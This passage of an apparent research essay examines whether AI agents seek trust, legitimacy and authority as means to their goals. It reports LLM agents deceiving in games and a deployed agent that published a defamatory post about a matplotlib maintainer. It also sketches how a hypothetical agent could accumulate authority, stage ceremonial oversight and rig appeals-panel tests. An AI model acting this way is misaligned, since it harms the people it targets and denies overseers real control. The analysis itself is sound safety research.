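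Trust is itself one of these shared means. An agent working to win the finance director's confidence may look the same whatever it wants that confidence for. This is the case in the bottom row of the table, where every kind of agent is certain to behave well and the estimate never changes.

But agents with different goals can't behave identically in every situation, because their goals conflict somewhere. The director learns more if the record includes situations where they conflict.

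A varied record is more likely to distinguish between the three bookkeepers. A thousand correct invoices are close to one observation repeated a thousand times. The record is more informative if the agent has also reported its own errors, handled a competitor's enquiry and worked unsupervised for a week, because the three bookkeepers would want different things in at least some of those cases.

An agent that admits a mistake and loses a contract as a result also gives the director some evidence that it doesn't put contracts above everything else. Economists call statements that are free to make "cheap talk". *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* instead analyzes what happens when lies are costly, and increasingly so as they get bigger. In the equilibria the paper concentrates on, senders at the low end reveal their true position while those at the high end bunch together. Suppose sellers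 grade their own used machines out of ten, and bigger exaggerations cost them more. Buyers can work out the true grade behind a claimed 4, but a claimed 10 might come from an 8, a 9 or a 10. Lying costs make claims more informative, but least so at the top of the scale, where an agent's claim of complete reliability would also fall.

One unexpected check can reveal more about an agent than a long record of routine ones. Suppose enemies always tell the truth on routine checks, but only 30 per cent of the time when they think nobody will look. One unexpected check that finds a true report raises the estimated probability that the agent is not an enemy from 50 to 77 per cent, slightly more than the five reports did in the original calculation. Such checks are harder to arrange when the agent is good at recognising tests. An agent that suspects every question is a test will answer them all truthfully,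 which helps the client only as long as the suspicion lasts.

### Agents that remember one another

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had language-model agents play The Resistance: Avalon, a game that comes close to Sobel's model. Most players are on the good side and a minority are on the evil side, whose members usually know each other. For each mission, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly choose success or failure, and one failure normally ruins the mission. Evil players can sabotage a mission only if the others have let them onto the team, so they depend on trust.

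The agents, all running GPT-5.1, played 188 games in several sets. In most of them, each agent kept notes on the others. Each game revealed every role at the end, so the notes could record who had been evil.

In the longest run, the same five agents played 50 games. To measure reputation, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the agents' notes. By game 20 the agent Alice had 76 and Eve had 29. Over the remaining games, the two agents with the best reputations joined approved teams 150 times and the two with the worst 103 times, so the first pair joined 46 per cent more often. The gap was 38 per cent without the teams that agents chose for themselves.

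These agents treated a player's good reputation as a reason to rely on that player. The reputation was not necessarily deserved, because the game assigned roles at random each time, regardless of past roles. The notes described one agent, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good and never after games in which Bob was evil. An agent that drew good roles early on could therefore gain a good reputation by luck and still have it in a later game in which it was evil. The agents partly noticed this, and in game 35 Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

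A smaller set of 18 games varied how long the model reasoned before acting, from about 7.5 seconds per decision at the low setting to 107 at the high one. Evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of the 12 games at the medium and high settings (75 per cent), compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at the low setting (36 per cent). Like Sobel's enemy, an evil player who lets an early mission succeed gives up something of value to its own side in return for a place on a later team.

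The comparison is rough because a handful of games can mislead in either direction. None of the six low-setting games in the smaller set contained this strategy, but 36 per cent of the other low-setting games did. The prompt also told evil players, when they spoke, to deceive the others "while appearing trustworthy". The experiment shows that these agents can use trust as a means, and suggests that they do so more patiently when they reason for longer. It can't show whether they would deceive others without being told to, since the game set them against the other players.

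Memory seems to have helped the honest side overall. The evil team won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without, with both sets spread evenly over groups of five to ten players. The effect varied a lot with group size, and in eight-player games the evil team won more often with memory.

### Agents that declare their intentions

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the agents had no assigned enemy roles. Twenty agents running the small model GPT-5 mini each had about five neighbours and managed industry, clean industry and an army for up to 40 turns. They could attack a neighbour and take its industry. Industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers also told the agents, falsely, that clean industry could restore the biosphere.

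In most versions, each agent announced whom it would attack next, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with the agents' actions on the next turn and counted every mismatch as a lie. They found that 44 per cent of declarations were false when the prompt gave no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when it explicitly allowed lying.

Most of the false declarations were either bluffs, in which the agent announced an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the target it had named. Permission to lie raised diversions from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations. Backstabbing, an attack after a promise of peace, made up only about 0.4 to 2 per cent.

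Some versions also gave agents a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. The summaries did not change the overall rate of lying, but they made backstabbing even rarer. In these versions, the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out also fell from 13 per cent to none, although the number of attacks hardly changed.

A neighbour who believes a promise of peace may leave itself undefended, so this promise invites trust more clearly than any other declaration in the game. Backstabbing fell, as one would expect if the agents protected this trust because it was useful to them. Bhandary and colleagues suggest fear of retaliation, picked up from training data, as one possible explanation. But if the agents had cared about being believed in general, they should have told fewer lies of every kind once neighbours could see their records, and they didn't.

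The measure also has two weaknesses. An agent might sincerely declare an attack, then drop the plan because its target had since built a larger army, and the researchers would count this as a bluff. The backstabbing figure is a share of all declarations, so it would be low if agents seldom promised peace, even if they valued their promises very little.

### An agent that wanted its code accepted

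The best-documented case of a deployed agent seeking acceptance dates from February 2026. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) is an account by the person the agent attacked, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. People download this Python library for drawing charts about 130 million times a month. After a surge of poor contributions written with AI, the project had begun to require that a human who understood the code vouch for every change.

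An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets language models act on their own from somebody's computer. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to an issue that the project had labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy and presented invented details as fact. In a second post it drew lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised, and kept proposing changes to other projects.

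The mission stated on the agent's website was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code". Accepted code is a credential in open source, and contributors get it through a maintainer's approval. The agent tried to damage the credibility of the maintainer who had refused it rather than earn approval by following the project's rules. That would have been a quicker route to acceptance if it had worked. The attack failed, though Shambaugh believes that it would succeed today against the right person.

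The operator later came forward anonymously. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. After the agent reported the hostile reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the post appeared. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is probably a slip, since the lines around it are denials and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* took the statement as a denial.

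The published instructions don't mention attacking anyone, but they partly explain the attack. The job measured success by accepted code and gave the agent a blog, and the agent's personality file encouraged a combative manner. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down", though it also told it not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down was added. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. One piece of evidence for the first possibility is that the agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in, by Shambaugh's reconstruction.

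404 Media is more doubtful. Its article *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" agent and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from people.

Even if the agent acted alone, the case is poor evidence about agents with no status drive. Its personality file gave it a proud character to play, and the post reads like wounded pride. An agent that only wanted its code accepted would probably have foreseen that publicly insulting a maintainer would make other maintainers wary of it.

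The wish for acceptance may also belong to the person behind an agent. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), another maintainer, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" because recruiters and hiring managers look at them. Neil suspects that many people now ask a language model to pick projects, find faults in them and submit repairs, though they neither use nor care about the software. An agent that does this collects credentials for someone else and needs no ambition of its own.

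The news site Ars Technica covered Shambaugh's dispute with the agent, then admitted that its article contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as the system working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a good name to protect. Nobody could hold the agent to account in the same way, because its operator was unknown.

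Maintainers who can't check everything have started to discourage or restrict outside contributions. In 2026, Chiang reports, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying outsiders for reports of security flaws, and GitHub, the site that hosts most such projects, began to let maintainers accept proposed changes only from established collaborators. These measures reduce the number of submissions but shut out honest newcomers along with careless ones. They would not have stopped the xz attacker, who was already a maintainer.

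## Legitimacy: being accepted as entitled to decide

An agent can write good code and still lack the legitimacy to contribute it. Matplotlib requires a human to vouch for every change, so a flawless patch that an agent submits without that backing breaks the rule, even if people trust the agent's code.

An agent can meet this obstacle wherever its plans need other people to act. Suppose an agent schedules deliveries for 1,000 shops in a city centre. It only wants the lorries to arrive without queuing. It has no wish to rule anybody and doesn't care whether the shopkeepers admire it, but it needs them to keep to the times it sets.

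### Three reasons to obey

The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), gives three reasons why someone might obey a rule. They may fear punishment (coercion), see that obeying benefits them (self-interest), or feel that the rule ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). Hurd adds that real societies mix all three.

A ruler who relies on coercion has to spend heavily on surveillance, because people disobey when nobody is watching. Coercion also causes resentment, so each use makes people less likely to comply without force the next time. People who obey only out of self-interest need less policing, but they keep checking whether obeying still benefits them and are ready to leave when something better turns up. People who think a rule is legitimate have come to see following it as part of what they want, so they obey out of habit and need a special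 reason to disobey.

Much of this goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he argued that custom, personal advantage, affection and ideals are not a reliable enough basis for authority, even together, so those in charge also cultivate a belief in their own legitimacy. He presented this as a generalisation from experience.

Weber also distinguished authority by the grounds on which people accept it. Legal authority rests on belief in rules and in officeholders' right to give orders under them. Traditional authority rests on long custom, and charismatic authority on devotion to an exceptional person. Charismatic leaders tend to lose their following if they fail for long enough. Chinese emperors had to do public penance for droughts and floods, and sometimes had to abdicate.

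People who follow an AI agent because its forecasts keep coming true might stop after a run of bad ones. Legal authority should survive such a run better, because people obey the office rather than the personal qualities of whoever holds it. So an agent that wants people to carry out its plans for years has a reason to prefer being appointed to an office over being admired.

### What unwilling people cost

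Suppose the delivery agent needs 10 units of effort, in calls, reminders and withheld slots, to make one unwilling shopkeeper follow a timetable. If all 1,000 shopkeepers are unwilling, enforcing each timetable takes 10,000 units. If 900 of them comply willingly because they accept that the agent is entitled to set the times, it has to chase only the other 100, which takes 1,000 units.

Hurd notes that legitimacy costs more than coercion at first but less in the long run. Suppose the agent has to spend 12,000 on hearings and explanations before the shopkeepers accept its right to decide. A single timetable would then cost 13,000 in total, compared with 10,000 by coercion. Two timetables would cost 14,000 instead of 20,000, and each further one would save another 9,000. As with reputation, an agent with only one thing to do may have little use for legitimacy.

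These sums leave out how well people do what they are told. Hurd quotes the political scientists Dahl and Lindblom, who thought legitimacy was especially useful in work that needs enthusiasm, loyalty and careful judgement. A shopkeeper who resents the timetable may accept the delivery on time but leave the crates blocking the pavement.

The agent can't tell from compliance alone whether people accept its authority. If 900 shopkeepers keep to their times, they may think the agent is entitled to set them, find the times convenient, or fear losing their slots. Hurd points out that all three motives produce the same behaviour, and that people's accounts of their motives are often biased. The agent would find out more by issuing a timetable that suits hardly anyone and carries no penalty for ignoring it.

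### What people accept, and why

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on people understanding an arrangement or taking it for granted. Some shopkeepers might accept the agent because their deliveries now arrive on time, and others because they think it shares out the unpopular early slots fairly. After some years, most might accept it because they can no longer imagine doing things differently.

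Hurd would say the shopkeepers who like punctual deliveries are obeying from self-interest. The agent would probably lose their acceptance first, because that acceptance depends on punctual deliveries.

*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, defines an organisation's legitimacy as its perceived appropriateness to a social system. It repeats earlier advice to drop the word "desirable" from Suchman's original definition, because the word invites confusion with status and reputation. The review also distinguishes organisations that people take for granted, which it calls "accepted", from those that somebody has examined and approved, which it calls "proper". Shoppers may accept an old food company, while the government inspects it regularly and finds it proper. The company's legitimacy is less secure with the inspectors than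 with the shoppers, even if it always passes.

An agent that wants only compliance would therefore gain most from being taken for granted, the kind of acceptance that involves the least attention. People then neither praise the agent nor question its decisions.

Whether people accept a newcomer depends partly on its label. In *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, Thaler (2026) ran two survey experiments with 1,866 participants in total. The strongest and most consistent predictor of whether people judged an organisation proper was how well they thought it fitted a familiar category. Authorisation and endorsement by others also mattered, but their effects were uneven. The participants were judging organisations, so the results are only suggestive for AI. If they carry over, shopkeepers would accept "scheduling software" more readily than "an AI that controls deliveries", even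 if the two did the same things. The agent's operator could also keep the familiar label while the agent's powers grew.

The psychologist Tom Tyler emphasises fairness, above all fair procedure. On this account, a shopkeeper who gets a five o'clock slot may still keep to it if she had a chance to object and the agent treated her like everyone else. Tyler's research on why people follow the law relies on asking them about their attitudes. Eyal and Fu (2025), in *The Work of Legitimacy*, call the theory circular, because finding an authority fair is close to finding it legitimate. They add that psychologists disagree about whether a sense of fairness produces legitimacy or follows from it.

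A researcher can avoid the circularity by varying the procedure and counting who complies. The agent could give half the shopkeepers a hearing, issue equally inconvenient times to both halves, and compare how many in each half keep to them. This doesn't require asking anyone whether they felt fairly treated. An agent that issues timetables every week could run hundreds of such trials and learn which courtesies produce compliance, which is useful whether or not it cares about fairness.

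### From permission to appointment

At first the agent only suggests times. Once the shopkeepers accept it, they give it permission to write the times straight into their calendars. Next they delegate to it the job of settling clashes between shops without asking either side. Later the city council appoints it to allocate all the kerb space in the centre, and shops that never agreed to anything have to comply too.

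Each step makes the next more reasonable. Suppose an employee of the shopkeepers' association checks 200 of the agent's decisions a month, which takes her about 33 hours at ten minutes each. In the first month she corrects 20. A year later she corrects 2, so the association sensibly ends the checks and gives her other work. From then on nobody knows whether the agent's error rate is still 1%, and after a few years nobody at the association remembers how to draw up a timetable. When the council looks for someone to manage the kerbs, the agent is the only candidate with recent experience.

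This can happen even if the agent neither wants the council appointment nor plans for it. Whether it would then seek larger mandates is a separate question. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called a similar process across a whole society "gradual disempowerment". They argued that small advances in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because these institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation.

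Weber observed that a ruler with loyal guards and helpless subjects can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards the subjects, but still depends on the guards and officials. Eyal and Fu, following the sociologist Szelenyi, likewise consider the ruler's staff more important than the masses, who often obey because they see no alternative. If AI agents did the staff's work without question, a ruler might not need anyone to believe in the regime's legitimacy.

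Staff also decide more than their job descriptions suggest. Eyal and Fu argue that a law never fully settles what counts as obeying it. Officials settle the rest by designing forms, clarifying ambiguities and granting exemptions. More detailed rules tend to increase their discretion, because rules conflict and officials have to choose between them. An agent doing this work makes many decisions that nobody formally delegated to it.

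Weber distinguished influence from authority. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller ones has influence over them. It has authority once it can give them orders and expect them to obey whatever the orders contain. While the association's employee was reading the agent's decisions, the agent had something closer to influence. After she stopped, the shops carried out whatever timetable arrived. The agent's position is the same even though everyone still calls it an assistant. Weber remarked that chiefs and their staff often appear formally as the servants of the people they rule.

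### Who gets followed in a simulated village

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, studied how authority forms where no agent holds an office. They ran 18 language-model agents for 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. In each round, agents grouped into communities according to how close they felt to one another. The agents then made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their labour among three goods. Each agent chose its work freely, and each community pooled and shared what its members produced.

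The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely the others' final choices matched what it had proposed to them. Authority remained unequal throughout. The number of proposals an agent made predicted its authority far better than how sophisticated its speeches were or how much it had gained so far. Adding proposals to the statistical model raised the share of variation in authority that the model explained from about 10 to about 70 per cent. When all the agents started with the same skills, those that adjusted their work to suit the community gained no extra authority by doing so.

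Part of this result follows from the measure, because an agent that proposed nothing to others automatically scored zero. A proposal could also match another agent's choice without anyone having obeyed. For example, an agent would score well for telling a specialist to carry on with its speciality.

Ji and colleagues also used the prompts to supply much of the agents' social life, giving them family ties and starting levels of closeness and asking them to rate how far each other's actions showed respect or tried to command. When they removed the components for emotion, moral judgement and closeness, average authority fell by 39 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They report a fall of 70 per cent with both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, but the averages for those two models are identical to three decimal places, which is unlikely for different systems and makes this part of the result hard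 to rely on.

The prompts drew attention to respect and command, so the experiment can't show that agents indifferent to status would form the same hierarchy. But the link between proposals and authority is consistent with the delivery agent's case, where the agent gains influence by supplying the plans.

### Limits that come with an office

An appointment also constrains the agent. Weber noted that people owe obedience to a legal authority only within the scope of its office. A council that put the agent in charge of kerb space would probably make it publish its criteria, hear objections and submit to an appeals panel. The council could also end the appointment. An agent that did not care about fair procedure might still accept these terms to gain people's willing compliance.

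The more the agent would have to spend to force its decisions on people, the more review it would accept. Suppose each timetable is worth 15,000 to the agent. If it forces the timetable on 1,000 unwilling shopkeepers, it spends 10,000 and keeps 5,000. If the shopkeepers accept it, the agent spends 1,000 and keeps 14,000, but only when the reviewers approve the timetable. Assume that a blocked timetable is worth nothing and costs nothing to enforce, and ignore the initial spending on hearings. The agent does better under review as long as the reviewers block fewer than about 64 per cent of its timetables.

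Now suppose automatic fines reduce the loss from each unwilling shopkeeper from 10 to 1. Forcing a timetable through leaves 14,000, while acceptance leaves 14,900, so the agent would now put up with reviewers who block no more than about 6 per cent. The agent has not changed and the shopkeepers are just as unwilling, but the fines have made their acceptance less important to it, as loyal guards did for Weber's ruler.

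### Acceptance without the limits

An agent might also try to gain acceptance without submitting to any real control. This would sometimes take little effort, because people who take an arrangement for granted don't ask for hearings or appeals. Otherwise, the agent would need procedures that look proper but have no effect.

*Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, a 1977 paper by Meyer and Rowan, describes a conflict in human organisations between working efficiently and keeping up the ceremonies that bring them support. One way to handle this is to keep the ceremonies separate from the work. Eyal and Fu describe research on American employers who faced vague laws against discrimination. Their personnel departments set up grievance procedures and similar structures, which came to count as compliance even though they had drifted away from the aim of reducing discrimination.

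Separation can even protect an organisation whose members behave badly. *Acquiring Organizational Legitimacy Through Illegitimate Actions* examines eight controversial and possibly unlawful acts attributed to members of two social movement organisations. Spokespeople kept the acts apart from the organisations' respectable structures and drew attention to goals that the wider public shared, and the organisations gained support from important groups.

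An AI agent could easily do the same. A human official who sends individual replies to 1,000 objections has spent weeks on them, so a detailed reply is some evidence that somebody considered the objection. A language model can write 1,000 courteous and specific refusals in minutes without reconsidering a single decision. Similarly, a human who signed every decision without reading it would only appear to provide oversight.

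*The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* argues, however, that efforts to appear legitimate can set off vicious circles that reduce legitimacy, for instance when an organisation overstates its claims or overreacts to its faults. People may also test whether an appeals panel is genuine. Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's decisions are wrong and a genuine panel would catch half of those. In 1,000 appeals against randomly chosen decisions, a genuine panel should reverse about ten, and the chance that it would reverse none is roughly 1 in 23,000. An agent that knew about this test could have its panel reverse ten decisions that didn't matter to it, so outsiders would also need to look at which decisions the panel reversed.

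Appearances are therefore easiest to keep up where outsiders can't see the records or have no reason to look. Shopkeepers who are content with their slots, for example, have little reason to count other people's appeals.

### Authority that people hand over knowingly

The shopkeepers might also know what the agent does, like it, and vote to give it the job. Weber noted that authority can begin in a free contract, as when a worker agrees to follow an employer's instructions. People hand decisions to surgeons, arbitrators and accountants, and nobody thinks this disempowers them. If people understand what they have handed over and can take it back, the agent's reasons for wanting the job matter much less, just as people don't mind if a plumber works only for the money.

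This is a good answer to the complaint that any AI with authority must have taken it from someone, but it is a weaker reason to feel safe. A mandate only entitles the agent to decide. If its goals are badly chosen, it can do more harm with a valid mandate than without one, because people willingly carry out its plans. The vote also doesn't cover everyone affected, since residents whose street now gets the five o'clock lorries may not own a shop and so may have no vote.

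Consent can also go out of date. The system the shopkeepers voted for may now run on a different model. They may still have the right to dismiss the agent but have nobody left who can do its work, so dismissing it would mean weeks of blocked streets. Their association could borrow a planner from the next town, but not if every town has also handed over its timetable.

Authority that people give freely and knowingly is safe only as long as they can still judge the agent's work and manage without it. The association could have kept that ability with fairly little work. Checking 20 randomly chosen decisions a month instead of 200 would have taken its employee three hours and twenty minutes. If the agent's error rate had risen back from one in a hundred to one in ten, she would have found at least one mistake in about 88 per cent of months.

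## Whether ambition still expands without a status drive

The delivery agent now allocates all the kerb space in the city centre. Lorries still arrive late when the ring road is busy, so it might next ask the council for control of the loading bays there, and then of the traffic lights. Each request would make deliveries more punctual, so vanity would not be the motive. If premise 4 of the counterargument is true, such requests have no natural end, and an agent that seeks trust and authority only as means will keep wanting more of both.

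### Accumulation beyond need

People usually acquire far more than they need to stay alive. Bostrom attributes some of the excess to a wish for comfort, altruism or expensive private projects, but much of it to social concerns, since people use wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence. This might suggest that a superintelligence with no social world to compete in would stop once it had enough computing power to run its mind, perhaps with a virtual world attached.

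Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without a status drive would want only modest resources. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything its goal required, or use them to think faster, run for longer and build backups and defences. Expansion would also take little effort. Once the superintelligence could build a space probe that copies itself, one successful probe would be enough to settle much of the reachable universe, so even a slight benefit would justify launching it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to plan better for the planet and guard it more heavily.

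Even a tiny goal can become open-ended in this way. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would matter less than the one before, but if checking had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would never stop checking or acquiring resources for more checks.

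Standing is more limited than matter and energy. An agent that wants as much of something as possible can turn almost any amount of trust into money and equipment, but one that wants punctual lorries in one city, like the valve maker, eventually runs out of people whose trust would help. Gaining more trust also doesn't become easier as quickly as building more probes does. An AI agent can talk to 10,000 people at once with little effort per conversation, but it will usually win over the most willing people first. The others may want concessions, which conversation can't replace.

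The need for safeguards is more direct for standing, because people can withdraw their support at any time. Suppose the delivery agent needs five votes on a council of nine to keep its job, and each councillor who supports it has a one-in-ten chance of changing sides before the vote. With five supporters, it keeps the job only if none changes sides, which happens 59 per cent of the time. A sixth supporter raises its chance to 89 per cent, a seventh to 97, an eighth to 99.5 and a ninth to 99.9.

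If winning over a councillor is as bad for the agent as losing 5 percentage points of its chance of success, it stops after seven of the nine. If doing so is only as bad as losing a tenth of a point, the agent courts all nine, and then perhaps the candidates for next year's election, even though it doesn't care about friends or rank.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or whose rivals are about as powerful as it is. An agent that starts late may find that others already hold everything within reach. For now, AI agents that work among people and other agents are closer to these exceptions than to a superintelligence with no rivals.

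### Reasons to stop

Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an agent's goals may be easy to satisfy, or that it may care only about the near future, like Gallow's Sia fetching the milk. The delivery agent has reason to leave next year's councillors alone if its task ends on Friday.

Grace's other objection is about the effort a takeover requires, and resembles Gallow's point about the billion dollars. Taking over the universe would help Grace find some good romance if it took no effort, but nobody would consider it as a step in the plan. People expect AI to be different because a takeover would be easier for an AI, but Grace asks how much easier, and whether that is enough to turn a laughable plan into the obvious one. The delivery agent could probably improve punctuality by getting itself put in charge of the city, but the campaign might take years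 and make enemies, while asking for a second loading bay takes one message. This comparison can change as agents become more capable, so the objection is stronger for today's systems than for later ones.

Bostrom also assumes that the agent notices and takes every worthwhile opportunity. Grace describes a spectrum that begins with an ordinary thermostat, moves on to one that also opens and closes the windows, and much further along reaches a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Grace doubts that buyers want the last kind, since employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. A delivery agent from the middle of the spectrum would set good timetables and never think about the ring road. The results of the office tasks run by Wiedermann-Möller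 and colleagues fit this picture fairly well, since most of the agents did not take even a useful, permitted shortcut, though the tasks were short.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the main reply in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They compare a person's wish for oxygen with the wish for wealth, nice experiences or "the acclaim of your peers". A diver who has enough air stops thinking about air, but the other wishes are harder to satisfy. A person with even one wish that can't be satisfied can't be fully satisfied, however many other wishes are met. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with many messy goals would probably have at least one goal that can't be satisfied. It might also never be certain that it had succeeded,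 or it might have something to defend until the end of time.

On this account, an AI that does not want acclaim can still have endless ambition, because that ambition has several sources and any one of them is enough. The AI also need not be hostile to cause harm. Yudkowsky and Soares note that chimpanzees are endangered although many people care about them, because people also want land and wood and can take the chimpanzees' habitat without giving up their own.

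But an agent that always wants more may still avoid risky ways of getting it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might be able to overpower humanity but can't be confident of succeeding. Their lower odds of success give them less reason to try, because they have to weigh the gains from cooperating against those from an attack that might fail. If developers can't build reliably safe AIs, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy.

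Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops this idea with numbers. It proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, using the formula

utility = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures how strongly it avoids risk. With α at 0.01, the first $100 provides 63 per cent of the utility that unlimited wealth would provide, and $400 provides 98 per cent. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Rebelling is then worth 0.5 to it. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, a promise of $394 is worth slightly more than that. Spread out over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe.

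The same reasoning applies to mandates. Suppose the delivery agent has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the city centre if it asks for nothing else. It could instead campaign to run deliveries for the whole region, with a 50 per cent chance of success, but it would lose everything if it failed. If the centre is worth 1 to the agent and the region 10, campaigning has an expected value of 5 and staying put 0.95, so it campaigns. If the region is worth only 1.1, campaigning has an expected value of 0.55, so it stays put, although it would still prefer to have the region.

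Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that an AI would never be satisfied, and Shulman and Forethought may also be right that it could be content to leave people in charge. An agent that always has some use for more will take more when doing so is safe and uses few resources. When expansion uses many resources or might fail, the agent's choice depends much more on how steeply the value of each further gain declines. Forethought concedes that an AI nearly certain of success would rebel anyway, and that caution learned on small bets might not extend to a chance at world domination. In its first experiments, caution did extend a long way, though imperfectly.

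### Means that restrain one another

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* ("terminal" means final), add a limit that doesn't depend on satisfaction or risk. They imagine someone who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But a molten oven or smashed eggs would be a disaster while the baker is out getting cocoa powder, because the baker still needs both. So a goal pursued as a means comes with unstated conditions against spoiling the other means to the same end.

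In a restaurant where several chefs work for its success and nobody knows what the next customer will order, each chef's goals come with more conditions. Clean plates, counter space and money help with nearly every dish. A chef who cared only about one cake might take them all, but a chef who cares about the restaurant leaves them for the others, cleans a counter when it is convenient, and puts the eggs back where people will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell see this as the beginnings of corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people understand and correct it. They suggest, as a research idea, building a mind with no final goals, only goals that are means to something else, like getting cocoa powder for a cake.

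The same conditions apply to standing that an agent wants only as a means. An agent that wanted a "best-run city" award because it would reassure shopkeepers would not neglect the deliveries to win it, whereas one that valued the award for its own sake could neglect them if the judges didn't look, or let them collapse after the ceremony.

Wentworth and Lorell recognise that this protects only what serves the shared goal. The chef might be happy to ruin a taxi driver in another city. Likewise, this protects people affected by the delivery agent only while the agent needs them, so it does not protect a resident who never orders anything.

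### Two agents compared

Suppose two agents run deliveries in neighbouring cities. One wants only punctual deliveries, while the other wants punctual deliveries and also has a status drive.

| Situation | Agent with a status drive | Purely instrumental agent |
|---|---|---|
| When it has enough | When it outranks everyone it compares itself with | When more standing would cost more than it would help |
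| A rival gains | It loses rank | It loses only if the rival took something it needed |
| Someone insults it | It wants redress, whatever the effect on deliveries | It responds if the insult could lose it cooperation |
| It receives an honour without power | It values the honour | It values the honour only if that helps persuade people |
| It could use force or secrecy instead of standing | Force may win deference, but secrecy wins no recognition | It uses whichever costs least |
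| Nobody is watching | It gains no recognition from good work | It does the work if deliveries depend on it |

An open-ended task can expand an agent's ambition further than a desire for rank would. An agent that ranks first only has to defend its place, unless it starts comparing itself with agents elsewhere. An agent that values reputation only as a means to making as many punctual deliveries as possible can keep expanding as long as there is another city to serve.

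An instrumental agent has no reason to mind if the neighbouring agent wins a national prize. But if the two councils merge and will keep only one agent, the instrumental agent has to compete for first place, as the families in the marriage model did.

An agent's reaction to an insult is also harder to interpret than it looks. When a drunken shopkeeper calls the instrumental agent a parasite, it can ignore him. When a respected shopkeeper falsely accuses it of taking bribes, it may respond more harshly than the vain agent would, because hundreds of people might stop keeping to its times. It might even pretend to be furious, since people believe threats from someone prone to fury, as Dafoe and colleagues noted of human leaders. It would be a clearer sign of a status drive if an agent gave something up to punish an insult that nobody else heard, from someone it would never deal with again.

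Neither the instrumental agent nor the vain one is safe when unobserved. Either might conceal a mistake, because fear of a bad record restrains them only where others may find out. They differ more over useful work that nobody will notice. If a timetable error would delay three lorries at four in the morning and everyone would blame the weather, the instrumental agent corrects it. The vain agent also wants punctual lorries, but it might spend the time on something visible instead. So an agent that does a lot of careful, unnoticed work probably isn't vain, though this is little evidence that its goal is good.

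### Three offers

People could test the difference by making both agents the same three offers. The agents must believe the offers are real, and the offers must separate recognition from its uses.

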